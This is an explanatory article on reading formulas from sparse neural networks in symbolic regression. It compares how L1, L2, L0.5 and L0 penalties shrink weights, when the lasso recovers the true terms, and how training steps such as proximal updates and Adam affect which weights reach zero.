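# Reading formulas from sparse neural networks: L1 and L2 penalties, surviving terms and their stability

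## How a neural network can be written as a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, without fixing the formula's form in advance. It has to find both the functions (a square, a sine, an exponential) and the numbers that multiply them. Most programs generate many formulas, score each against the data, and make new ones by altering and recombining the best. A smaller family of methods instead trains a neural network built from known functions. A penalty during training pushes most of the network's weights to zero, and a person can write out what remains as an equation.

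An equation has an advantage over an ordinary curve fit outside the range of the data. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. It matched those minutes closely but then dropped below room temperature, which a cooling object cannot do. An equation from PySR, a widely used program that searches over formulas, predicted later temperatures better.

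### Weights, units and training

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, and the basic part of it is the unit, also known as a node or neuron. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, its activation function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains to beginners that the weights express how much each input matters to the result. In an ordinary network, all units in a layer usually share one activation function. A common choice is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

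Training means choosing weights and biases that make the outputs match the data. The training loss measures the mismatch as a single number, usually the squared difference between prediction and measurement, averaged over all data points. Gradient descent lowers the loss over hundreds or thousands of steps. In each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, then moves that weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss.

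The weights normally start at random values. A seed is the number that fixes these values and the other random choices of a training run, so reusing the seed repeats the run. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the whole procedure in about a dozen lines of code, with the seed as one of the settings. In its example, a network of one unit starts from random weights and after 500 steps comes within 2.2 degrees of the direction a person had picked by reasoning about the data. The starting weights hardly matter with one unit, but they matter more in larger networks, whose loss generally has many local minima, low points from which every small step leads upwards. In *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023) warn that the solution is often highly sensitive to the starting values.

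### Why an ordinary network cannot be read

In a literal sense every trained network is already a formula. Linka and Kuhl (2022), in *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery*, wrote out a very small one. Its input x is the stretch of a piece of material, its output is the stress, and between them lie two layers of two tanh units each. With the weights renumbered for simplicity, it is:

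h₁ = tanh(w₁x + b₁), h₂ = tanh(w₂x + b₂)

g₁ = tanh(w₃h₁ + w₄h₂ + b₃), g₂ = tanh(w₅h₁ + w₆h₂ + b₄)

stress ≈ w₇g₁ + w₈g₂ + b₅

The network has eight weights and five biases in total, and substituting its equations into one another gives tanh functions nested inside tanh functions. Linka and Kuhl wrote that the weights and biases have "no clear physical interpretation". Tanh is a general-purpose function, and the stress curve gets its shape from all the tanh functions together, so no single weight corresponds to a property of the material.

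The thirteen numbers are not unique. Swapping the two units of a layer, along with every number attached to them, leaves the predictions unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every number attached to a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). These two changes alone give 64 different sets of weights for the same curve.

One way to get a formula from a neural network is to train an ordinary network and then fit simple expressions to its parts, as *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) does. The other is to build the network so that it can be read directly as a formula.

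### A network of known functions

Suppose that the tanh units give way to functions familiar from a textbook. Take one input x and five units, which compute x, x², x³, sin x and exp x (that is, e to the power x). The output is their weighted sum:

ŷ = w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + w₄ sin x + w₅ exp x

Each of the five functions is a candidate term, a function that the network may include in its final formula. Each output weight is now the coefficient of a term, and reading the network means copying down five numbers. The result is in closed form: it uses a finite number of standard operations and functions. (The tanh network is in closed form too, so the property does not by itself make a formula readable.)

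Working systems do the same on a larger scale. In *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026) let the user pick functions from a library that includes powers, roots, sines, exponentials and logarithms. They stack two layers of units that compute these functions, so one function can be nested inside another. Every operation that survives training has an explicit form, so ordinary algebra software can turn the trained network into a single expression.

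Now let the data come from

y = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x

With perfect measurements, minimising the squared error would return exactly these two coefficients and three zeros. Real measurements contain noise, and then many other combinations fit about equally well. Here is one with all five terms:

ŷ = 0.28x + 1.49x² − 0.05x³ + 0.50 sin x + 0.02 exp x

For x between −1 and 1, this formula stays within about 0.02 of the true curve. Close to zero, sin x is almost equal to x − x³/6, so the terms in x and x³ can replace part of the sine. This approximation fails further from zero. At x = 8, the five-term formula gives 132, while the true value is 97.

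The formula with two terms is simply

ŷ = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x

The support of a trained network is the set of terms with nonzero coefficients. Here the support is x² and sin x, while the longer formula's support is the entire list. Five candidate terms allow 2⁵ = 32 supports, including the empty one, and finding a formula mostly means finding the right support.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues stress that methods of this kind can recover only formulas that the functions on the list can express. Without sin x on the list, training could at best have produced an approximation of it, such as 0.8x − 0.13x³. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) describes an example from engineering. The exact solution of the Colebrook equation, which describes friction in pipes, needs the Lambert W function, and a formula search without that function on its list returned logarithmic approximations.

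### Data error plus a penalty

Squared error alone gives training no reason to prefer two terms to five. The usual remedy is to add a charge for the weights to the loss:

loss = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ × penalty(w)

The sum runs over the n data points and measures the data error. The penalty depends only on the weights and is multiplied by the penalty strength λ, which McCulloch and colleagues write as α. At λ = 0, only the data error matters. At a very large λ, the solution that minimizes the total has all its coefficients at or near zero and doesn't describe the data. The useful formulas come from values in between, where a term has to reduce the data error by enough to offset the penalty it adds.

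Three penalties are common in this field: the sum of the absolute weights (L1), the sum of the squared weights (L2) and the number of nonzero weights (L0). In the small example, replacing the five-term formula with the true one lowers the L0 penalty from 5 to 2 and the L1 penalty only slightly, from 2.34 to 2.30, but raises the L2 penalty from 2.55 to 2.89. An L2 penalty would therefore favour the formula with the three unnecessary terms.

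In larger networks, the penalty also has to remove whole units. Gao and colleagues use y = 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1 as an example. Their smallest network that fits it has six units per layer, but the formula needs only one. They add a penalty that groups all the weights leading out of a unit, and this brings the outgoing weights of the other five to zero.

### Origins

The penalised objective comes from statistics. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the lasso to address weaknesses in the two standard ways of improving a regression with many variables. Subset selection, which keeps some variables and drops the others, gives readable models, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different selection. Ridge regression, which uses the L2 penalty, is more stable but sets no coefficients to zero. The lasso limits the sum of the absolute values of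 the coefficients, which makes some of them exactly zero, so it fits the coefficients and selects the variables in one calculation. Applied to eight clinical measurements from prostate cancer patients, it kept three.

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015; published in a journal in 2016) uses sparse regression to find the laws of motion of physical systems. The method is called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It uses measurements of a system over time and the rates at which the measured quantities change. The user builds a table with one column per candidate function, such as constants, polynomials and sines, and the regression looks for the few columns that reproduce the rates. The only assumption about structure is that few terms matter. The lasso can select the terms, but for large data sets Brunton and colleagues proposed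 a loop that needs less computation: fit all the coefficients by least squares, set those below a cutoff to zero, fit the remainder again, and repeat until the selection stops changing. They also write λ for the cutoff, although it does not multiply a penalty. The five-term example is a small version of the SINDy problem, with y in place of a rate of change.

SINDy returns a weighted sum of the listed functions. It can include a sine of some unknown combination of two variables only if the user has listed that exact combination. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, removed this restriction with the equation learner (EQL), a layered network whose units compute the identity, a sine, a cosine, a sigmoid (another S-shaped curve) or the product of two inputs. They trained it by gradient descent on the data error plus λ times the L1 penalty. In a test on a simulated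 pendulum, one trained network gave the formulas y₁ = 0.103x₂ and y₂ = sin(−x₁), which match the true law except that the exact coefficient is 0.102. The training inputs ranged from −2 to 2. On test inputs outside that range but between −4 and 4, the equation learner's typical error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an ordinary tanh network.

Constitutive neural networks introduced candidate terms that specialists could already interpret. Linka and Kuhl open their paper by saying that a neural network can tell an engineer "nothing" about the physics of a material. Their alternative takes its terms from a century of work on how the stress in a material depends on its deformation. The version for rubber-like materials has eight terms, which are powers and exponentials of two measures of deformation. When certain weights are zero, it reduces to an established model, such as the neo-Hookean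 or the Mooney-Rivlin law, and the remaining weights correspond to stiffnesses and similar material constants. Training selects among the 2⁸ = 256 possible models that the eight terms allow.

Some later methods train without a list of functions. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) fits a flexible curve on every connection and matches each curve to a known function only afterwards. Gao and colleagues use units that shift continuously between exponentials, sines, powers and logarithms during training. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) still applies the older method, in this case to a correction for a turbulence model. It trains the network first, then adds the L1 penalty, then retrains the weights that survive.

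### Three questions about a recovered formula

A formula that fits the data closely may still be wrong. Jacobson and colleagues tested their network on 31 known physics formulas. On fresh data, all 31 results had an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but only 19 had the structure of the true formula. Sometimes the data are not enough to identify the right formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that with slight noise, x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable at large x, although the logarithm may be the scientifically important part.

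A network written as a formula can still be hard to understand. One network that Gao and colleagues trained came out as a formula with 48 operations and 519 constants, which was hardly more legible than a tanh network. A separate rewriting step then shortened it to 0.796 exp(z₂) sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. Even a short formula can predict well without helping its reader understand the mechanism. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) compares prediction without understanding to the Oracle of Delphi, whose accurate forecasts often ended in disaster for lack of understanding.

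The terms that survive in a formula may change when someone repeats the training, changes the penalty or collects new data. In 1996, Tibshirani recomputed the lasso on 200 resampled versions of the prostate data. The lasso had originally kept three measurements, but for one of them, the weight of the prostate, the central 90% of the resampled coefficients included zero. Networks can also vary with their random starting weights. When Martius and Lampert tested their network on a formula containing the product (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁), nine of ten runs ended in an approximation with the wrong terms. After they removed cosine from the functions the network could use, the runs always found the right formula. Jacobson and colleagues had no known formula to check against when they studied 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals. Independent PySR runs on the same data returned different mixtures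 of roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, with R² on held-out data between about 0.60 and 0.93, and their own network produced yet another formula, with an R² of 0.79.

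## How L1 and L2 penalties shrink weights

A penalty acts on all the weights of a network at once, but its effect is easiest to see on one coefficient. Take a single candidate term, scaled so that its squared values average 1, and let w be its coefficient. Without a penalty, training would return the value z that minimises the squared error, and the error grows with the squared distance from z. The two penalised losses are then:

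L1: ½(w − z)² + λ|w|

L2: ½(w − z)² + ½λw²

Halving the data error removes a factor of 2 from the results and otherwise changes only the scale of λ.

### One coefficient

At the bottom of a smooth curve the slope is zero. The slope of the L2 loss is (w − z) + λw, so its minimum lies at

w = z/(1 + λ)

The L1 loss has a corner at w = 0 and needs more care. For positive w its slope is w − z + λ, which is zero at w = z − λ. This solution is positive only if z is greater than λ. For negative w the same reasoning gives w = z + λ, which is negative only if z is less than −λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, neither side has a minimum of its own, and the lowest point is the corner itself. One formula covers all three cases:

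w = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call the L1 rule soft thresholding. With λ = 0.5, a strong term with z = 2 gets the coefficient 1.5 under L1 and about 1.33 under L2. A weak term with z = 0.3 gets exactly 0 under L1 and 0.2 under L2. Tibshirani derived the same two rules for regressions with many uncorrelated variables. Ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by a constant factor, while the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by a constant amount and stops at zero.

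### Why L1 gives exact zeros

The difference comes from the slopes of the two penalties at zero. If the weak term's coefficient w rises slightly from 0, the data error falls at a rate of 0.3 per unit of w. The L1 penalty rises at a rate of 0.5, however small the step, so the total increases and the minimum is at zero. The L2 penalty has slope λw, which is only 0.005 at w = 0.01 and vanishes at zero. The first small step away from zero therefore always lowers the total, unless z is exactly 0. A larger λ shrinks the coefficient but does not make it zero. Even at λ = 100, the weak term's coefficient is about 0.003.

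The same contrast appears in the steps of gradient descent. Qasim and Javed (2026), in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, write the L2 step as a multiplication of each weight by a factor slightly below 1, followed by the usual step for the data error. This is why machine-learning papers often call the L2 penalty weight decay. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the factor is 0.95. If the data error had no slope at all, a weight of 0.3 would still be at 0.0018 after 100 steps. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.05 per step, which brings the same weight to zero in six. (Ordinary gradient descent then tends to jump back and forth across zero, so exact zeros in practice require a modified step or a cutoff.)

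Tibshirani's original paper also illustrates the penalties geometrically for two coefficients. A limit on |w₁| + |w₂| confines the coefficients to a square standing on one corner, and a limit on w₁² + w₂² confines them to a disc. Curves of equal data error are ellipses around the unpenalised solution. As the ellipses grow, they often touch the square first at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The disc has no corners, so the ellipses usually touch it first at a point where both coefficients are nonzero.

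### The bias of surviving coefficients

The constant slope of the L1 penalty also shrinks the terms that survive. At the minimum of the total error, this slope balances the slope of the data error, so a surviving coefficient is always closer to zero than the value that best fits the data. The strong term ends at 1.5 instead of 2, and a term with z = 10 would end at 9.5. The relative shrinkage is largest just above the threshold, where a term with z = 0.6 survives with a coefficient of only 0.1. L2 also biases the coefficients, but it shrinks them all by the same proportion and would reduce 10 to 6.7.

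Shrinkage matters when the coefficients have a physical meaning. If a coefficient is the stiffness of a material, an L1 penalty makes the material look softer than it is. McCulloch and colleagues warn that the bias from L1 "may aggressively change the results". Training the surviving weights again without the penalty, called a refit, removes the shrinkage but cannot bring back a term that the penalty has eliminated.

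### Terms that can replace one another

Real candidate terms overlap, and the penalties then differ in how they divide a coefficient. In the extreme case, two terms have identical values at every data point, and the data determine only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. Every split fits equally well, so the penalty alone decides:

| w₁ and w₂ | L2: sum of squares | L1: sum of absolute values | L0.5: sum of square roots | L0: number of terms |
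|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2 |

(The square roots are of the absolute values.) The L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split, which keeps both terms. The L1 penalty is 1 for every split without a negative coefficient, so it rules out large coefficients that cancel each other but does not favor any of the remaining splits. Only the penalties with a power below 1 are lowest when a single term has the whole coefficient, and they do not determine which term that is.

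With an L1 penalty, the estimated coefficients can depend on the order in which the variables are listed. Breheny points out in *High dimensional data analysis* that this can happen with coordinate descent, a standard lasso algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time.

An L2 penalty also pulls coefficients towards each other when terms are similar but not identical. Tibshirani generated data from y = 6x₁ + 3x₂ without noise and varied the correlation between x₁ and x₂. With no correlation, ridge regression shrank both coefficients in proportion. With a strong correlation, one coefficient could grow as the penalty became stricter. For a correlation of 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the ridge formula gives coefficients of about 5.0 and 3.5, so the smaller one has risen from 3. An L2 penalty can thus misrepresent how much each of two similar terms contributes.

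### Elastic net, L0.5 and L0

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combined the two penalties:

λ₁ Σ|wᵢ| + ½λ₂ Σwᵢ²

The L1 part of the elastic net still produces exact zeros, and the L2 part makes the solution unique. Strongly correlated terms tend to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. This is useful when the variables are, say, genes that act as a group, but it can also leave a formula with two nearly interchangeable terms where one would do. The elastic net also shrinks twice. For a single coefficient, it soft-thresholds the value and then divides it by 1 + λ₂.

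The power can also be lowered below 1. The L0.5 penalty adds λ√|w| for each weight. Its slope, λ/(2√|w|), is very steep near zero and gentle for large weights, so it eliminates small terms and barely shrinks large ones. The L0 penalty adds a fixed λ for every nonzero weight. With λ = 0.5, a term with z = 2 stays and keeps its full coefficient, because including it lowers the halved data error by ½ · 2² = 2, which is more than the penalty of 0.5. In general, a term stays whenever |z| is greater than √(2λ).

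With all penalty strengths set to 0.5, the single coefficient becomes:

| Penalty | z = 2 | z = 0.3 | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.33 | 0.20 | yes |
| L1 | 1.50 | 0 | yes |
| Elastic net | 1.00 | 0 | yes |
| L0.5 | 1.81 | 0 | no |
| L0 | 2.00 | 0 | no |

Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest point overall. Among penalties of the form |w|^q, L1 is the only one that is convex and also gives exact zeros, which explains much of its popularity.

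The L0.5 penalty is not convex, so gradient descent can end in the wrong minimum even with one coefficient. For z = 2 the best value is 1.81, but zero is also a local minimum because the penalty is so steep there. Gradient descent converges to zero from w = 0.01 and to 1.81 from w = 0.02. The random starting weights can therefore determine whether a good term survives.

The steepness causes numerical trouble too. Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon (2021), in *Symbolic regression for scientific discovery*, trained an equation learner to forecast wind speed in three Danish cities. They chose L0.5 because earlier tests with this type of network had produced simpler expressions than L1 or L0. To keep gradient descent stable, they replaced √|w| for weights smaller than a chosen number a by the smooth curve

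√(−w⁴/(8a³) + 3w²/(4a) + 3a/8)

The curve joins √|w| at |w| = a but is flat at w = 0. Without the corner that √|w| has at zero, it can't produce exact zeros on its own, so a cutoff was needed to set the small weights to zero.

L0 has a different difficulty. Its penalty is constant except for a jump at zero, so its slope gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The direct alternative is to fit every possible support and compare the results. This is feasible for eight terms, but 30 terms already allow more than a billion supports. L0 also shares the instability of subset selection. McCulloch and colleagues nevertheless favour it for discovering material models, and they call L2 unsuitable. (They write L1/2 for the elastic net, which is easy to confuse with L0.5.)

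### Zeros under an L2 penalty

The rule that L2 gives no exact zeros holds when the penalty acts directly on a coefficient that can take any value. Networks built to yield formulas often fail to meet this condition in one of two ways.

In a layered network, the coefficient of a term is often the product of two weights, a and b, one in each of two successive layers. Many pairs give the same product. A coefficient of 1.5 could come from 3 and 0.5, for which ½(a² + b²) is 4.625, or from two weights of about 1.22, for which it is 1.5. No pair does better than that. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative,

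½(a² + b²) ≥ |ab|

and the two sides are equal when |a| = |b|. Training is free to choose the cheapest pair, so an L2 penalty on the factors amounts to an L1 penalty on the coefficient. Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proved this for any data error that depends on the factors only through their products. The lowest value of the loss is the same in both forms, and each local minimum in terms of the factors gives a local minimum in terms of the coefficients. For the weak term with z = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the minimum is at a = b = 0.

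Hoff used the result to compute the lasso with only ridge regressions, holding one set of factors fixed while solving for the other. On 100 simulated data sets with 100 variables each, the final losses agreed with those of coordinate descent to within 0.001%. Coefficients that are exactly zero at the minimum only approached zero during his iterations. Later work has taken up the idea because it replaces a penalty that has a corner with a smooth one. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) uses the inequality to build smooth substitutes for L1 and related penalties. *Hadamard Langevin dynamics for sampling the l1-prior* (2024) notes that the factored loss is no longer convex, although this is harmless for L1. It also cites findings that gradient descent on the factors tends towards sparse solutions even without a penalty.

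The constitutive network that McCulloch and colleagues studied contains such products. Its first term is w₂,₁w₁,₁(I₁ − 3), where I₁ is a measure of deformation, and three more of its eight terms have the same form. They point out that one weight in each pair is redundant, which reduces the network from sixteen parameters to twelve. If a program keeps both weights and penalises each of them, an L2 penalty acts as L1 on their product, the term's coefficient, and an L1 penalty acts as L0.5, because the smallest value of |a| + |b| for a given product ab is 2√|ab|. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper penalises, as well as whether it uses L1 or L2, to work out the actual penalty on a term.

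Zeros can also come from a constraint that forbids negative weights, which a designer may impose because a negative stiffness makes no physical sense. If the best unconstrained value is z = −0.3, the best permitted value is 0, with or without a penalty. Raising an L2 penalty may remove zeros that come from this constraint. Suppose that two normalised terms have a correlation of 0.9 and that least squares gives them the coefficients 1.2 and −0.2. The constraint holds the second coefficient at zero and moves the first to 1.02. With a weak L2 penalty of λ = 0.02, the second coefficient stays at zero. With λ = 0.5, the penalty pulls the coefficients towards each other strongly enough to make the second one positive, and the solution is about 0.51 and 0.28.

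### Units and scale

All the calculations with a single coefficient assumed a term whose squared values average 1. Without that assumption, the result depends on the units. For example, if the term is a length in metres and z = 0.3 per metre, the L1 penalty eliminates it at λ = 0.5. If the same lengths are measured in centimetres, the numbers are 100 times larger, so the same relationship needs a coefficient of only 0.003. The data error is unchanged, but the penalty on the coefficient is 100 times smaller, and the lasso keeps the term with a coefficient of 0.00295, which is 0.295 per metre. The L2 penalty also depends on units, but L0 doesn't because it only counts nonzero coefficients.

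In a library of functions the scales differ even when nobody changes the units. The running example of a formula, y = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x, shows how much damage this can do. Let the list contain only x, x² and sin x, with noise-free measurements spread evenly between −1 and 1. On this interval x and sin x are nearly collinear, with a correlation of 0.999, but x has slightly larger values. It can do the work of the sine with a smaller coefficient, about 0.72 instead of 0.8. With λ = 0.05, the lasso returns

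ŷ = 0.57x + 1.25x²

The sine is gone, and a false term has taken its place. If the user first divides each term by the square root of its average squared value, and converts the coefficients back afterwards, the same λ gives

ŷ = 1.39x² + 0.70 sin x

Both coefficients are too small, as the bias of L1 predicts, but the support is correct.

Normalising of this kind is the usual remedy. Tibshirani assumed that every variable had a mean of zero and an average square of 1. This is harder in a network, because scaling the inputs does not put the terms computed from them on a common scale. Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon scaled their weather data to lie between 0 and 1. For inputs spread evenly over that range, the typical size (root mean square) of x³ is 0.38, and that of exp x is 1.79. To contribute equally to the output, x³ needs a coefficient almost five times as large, so its L1 penalty is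 also almost five times as large. Inside a layered network, the size of a term also depends on the weights that feed into it, so it changes during training.

### What λ determines in a network

The slope argument for one coefficient extends to whole networks. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the $\ell_1$ Regularization*, considered a network with any differentiable data error L and an L1 penalty on its weights. They proved that at every local minimum

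- each nonzero weight satisfies λ = −sign(wᵢ) · ∂L/∂wᵢ, so the slope of the data error has size exactly λ;
- each zero weight satisfies |∂L/∂wᵢ| ≤ λ.

A weight whose slope is strictly smaller than λ in magnitude must therefore be zero. The strong and weak terms from the beginning satisfy both rules. The slope of the data error is −0.5 for the strong term at w = 1.5 and −0.3 for the weak term at w = 0.

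The theorem does not give the λ for a desired number of weights in advance, because the slopes are known only after training, so Shen and colleagues search for it. They train once with λ too high and once with λ too low, use the slopes from the trained network to pick a value in between, and repeat. They tested this on a simulated time series, with an ordinary network of 25,408 weights and a target of 2,000. After five rounds, 2,001 weights (7.88%) were left at λ = 0.0000724, and the test error was 0.0143. The best L2 network had an error of 0.0144, and the L2 networks kept all their weights at every penalty strength. On a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, L1 removed about 93% of the weights, and accuracy was 99.21%, compared with 99.38% for the best L2 network.

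These experiments support the claim that L1 controls the number of weights with little loss of accuracy. They fall slightly outside the theorem because the networks used an activation function with a corner, so the data error is not differentiable everywhere. They also do not test whether the right weights survived, because nobody knows a correct set of 2,001 weights for such a network.

Shen and colleagues also give λ a statistical meaning. Suppose the noise has variance v² and, before seeing any data, we expect the weights to follow a Laplace distribution of width s, which is sharply peaked at zero. The most probable weights given the data then minimise the summed squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 2v²/s. Doubling the typical size of the noise therefore quadruples λ. Qasim and Javed note that the L2 penalty corresponds in the same way to a normal distribution, which has no sharp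 peak at zero.

### When the lasso finds the true terms

A precise condition determines when the plain lasso's surviving terms are the true ones, and it follows from the lasso's bias. Suppose the lasso has kept exactly the true terms. Because it has shrunk their coefficients, part of the true signal remains unexplained, and a false term that resembles the true ones can explain some of that remainder. If moving the false term's coefficient away from zero lowers the data error at a rate greater than λ, the coefficient cannot stay at zero.

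Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turned this into the irrepresentable condition. In words: approximate each false term by a weighted sum of the true terms, using least squares. Give each weight in that sum a plus or minus sign according to the sign of the true term's coefficient in the real formula, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every false term. In symbols, let X₁ hold the values of the true terms, one column for each, and X₂ those of the false terms. With C₁₁ = X₁ᵀX₁/n and C₂₁ = X₂ᵀX₁/n, the condition is

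|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1 − η

for each false term, where β₁ contains the true coefficients and η is some positive margin. Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition holds, and λ grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data, the probability of finding exactly the true terms with the correct signs approaches 1. If a total exceeds 1 in size, that probability does not approach 1 for any choice of λ. (The proofs leave a small technical gap where a total approaches exactly 1.)

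Their smallest example has two true variables and a false one, x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e, where e is random noise. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 data points, the lasso selected x₃ before either true variable and never dropped it. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the lasso can find the right pair. The correlations among the variables are the same in both cases, so predicting the outcome also requires the signs of the true coefficients, which the user does not know beforehand.

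The condition also explains why the sine was lost. In the raw terms, the least-squares approximation of x by the true terms is 1.10 sin x, and because 1.10 is greater than 1, no value of λ would have given the correct support. After normalising, the total is 0.999, so the condition holds, but only by a margin of 0.001, which noise easily exceeds. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and λ = 0.05, there is still about a one in six chance that x re-enters the formula, even with 7,700 measurements.

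How often the condition holds depends on the number of terms. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation patterns and found that with 8 candidates, of which 2 were true, it held in 72.7% of cases. With 32 candidates, it held in 22.3% of cases for 8 true terms and 1.3% for 16. The condition always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of true terms. For three true terms, this limit is 0.2, and libraries of powers, sines and exponentials on a short interval are far from meeting it. Zhao and Yu mention using the lasso only for a first selection and then searching for the best subset within it. They also suggest penalties that shrink large coefficients less, though these make the optimization problem non-convex.

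The condition does not apply directly to a layered network. It assumes fixed columns of numbers, but a unit that computes sin(ax) produces a different column for each value of a, so C₁₁ and C₂₁ change during training. The proof also relies on the lasso being convex, so that any solution satisfying the slope conditions is the best one. In a network, the conditions of Shen and colleagues hold at every local minimum, including those that fit poorly. For example, if a coefficient is a product ab with an L1 penalty on both factors, a = b = 0 is a local minimum for every positive λ, no matter how much the term would improve the fit. The true support may also not be unique, since a cosine unit with a suitable bias computes the same function as a sine unit.

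A user can still run a partial check by freezing the inner weights, which makes the output layer an ordinary weighted sum, and computing the condition for any support that seems plausible. If the condition fails, an L1 penalty on that layer could not reliably have identified that support, even with unlimited data. Even if the condition holds, the inner functions may be the wrong ones.

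## Training a network until weights are exactly zero

Because the L1 penalty has a corner at zero, the loss can be lowest where many weights are exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent rarely reaches that point. Most training procedures therefore add a special step or a cutoff, whose details can change which terms survive.

### Why small weights jump around zero

In each step of gradient descent, the L1 penalty moves every nonzero weight towards zero by the same distance ηλ, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this distance is 0.001. A weight of 0.0004 that has almost no effect on the data error therefore moves to 0.0004 − 0.001 = −0.0006. The weight is now negative, so the next step adds 0.001 and returns it to 0.0004. It alternates between these two values for as long as training lasts. A smaller η makes the jumps smaller but doesn't end them, so the resulting formula still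 has a coefficient on every candidate term.

Even a weight that starts at exactly zero tends to leave it. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, point out that standard software uses sign(w) as the slope of |w|, and sign(0) is 0. At zero the penalty therefore has no effect, and any slope in the data error moves the weight away. Raff and Holt use a different slope at w = 0, where g is the slope of the data error:

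sign(g) · max(|g| − λ, 0)

For a weak term with g = −0.3 and λ = 0.5, this is 0, so the weight stays at zero. For a strong term with g = −2, it is −1.5, and the weight grows. The rule preserves zeros but does not create them, so Raff and Holt add a test that removes weights whose data slope is small compared with λ. They worked with linear classifiers, one with 16.6 million inputs, not layered networks.

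### The proximal step

Proximal gradient descent handles the data error and the penalty separately. An ordinary step on the data error alone gives u = w − ηg. Soft thresholding then applies the penalty, with ηλ in place of λ as the threshold. If the weights cannot be negative, the result is

w = max(0, u − ηλ)

For u = 0.0004 and ηλ = 0.001, the difference u − ηλ is −0.0006, which is below 0, so the weight is set to 0. *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a weight shrinks and "once it changes sign it is set to exactly zero". *Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) uses this step because the usual optimisers bring weights close to zero but are unlikely to make any of them exactly zero.

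A weight at zero can become nonzero again. The ordinary step moves it to −ηg, and it stays nonzero after thresholding if |g| is greater than λ. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' proof that, at a local minimum, a zero weight must have a data slope no larger than λ in magnitude.

*Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (Geisler, Jailin and Baranger, 2026) applies the non-negative version to models of elastic materials. The network builds a material's stored energy from functions that each take one deformation measure and have a non-negative amplitude. After each training step, the method replaces each amplitude with max(0, amplitude − ηλ). The training loss also includes the L1 penalty, so the penalty acts on each amplitude twice per step. A program that used only the proximal step with the same λ could end with different terms.

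### How Adam changes the penalty

Many of these networks train with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of a weight's slope and a running average of the squared slope, whose square root s measures how large the slope typically is. It then moves the weight by

η · m/(s + ε)

in the direction that lowers the loss, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

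When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's slope by s. If η and λ are both 0.001, the penalty contributes about 0.000001 to each step for a weight with a typical slope of 1, and about 0.0001, a hundred times as much, for a weight with a typical slope of 0.01. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) analysed this effect for the L2 penalty in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and showed that weights with large slopes shrink less than they would under a uniform decay. Their alternative, AdamW, subtracts ηλw separately, without dividing by s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the difference as a problem that is easy to miss. Loshchilov and Hutter did not analyse the L1 penalty, but Adam divides its slope by s in the same way.

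In the extreme case where a weight has no effect on the data error, its slope comes only from the penalty, so s equals λ. Provided ε is much smaller than λ, the weight then moves towards zero by about η per step, so raising the penalty strength λ tenfold would not remove it any faster.

Adam divides the slope of the data error by s too, so it does not move the minima of the loss, but it changes how fast each weight approaches zero. When a network has many minima and training has a limited number of steps, this can affect which weights are small at the end.

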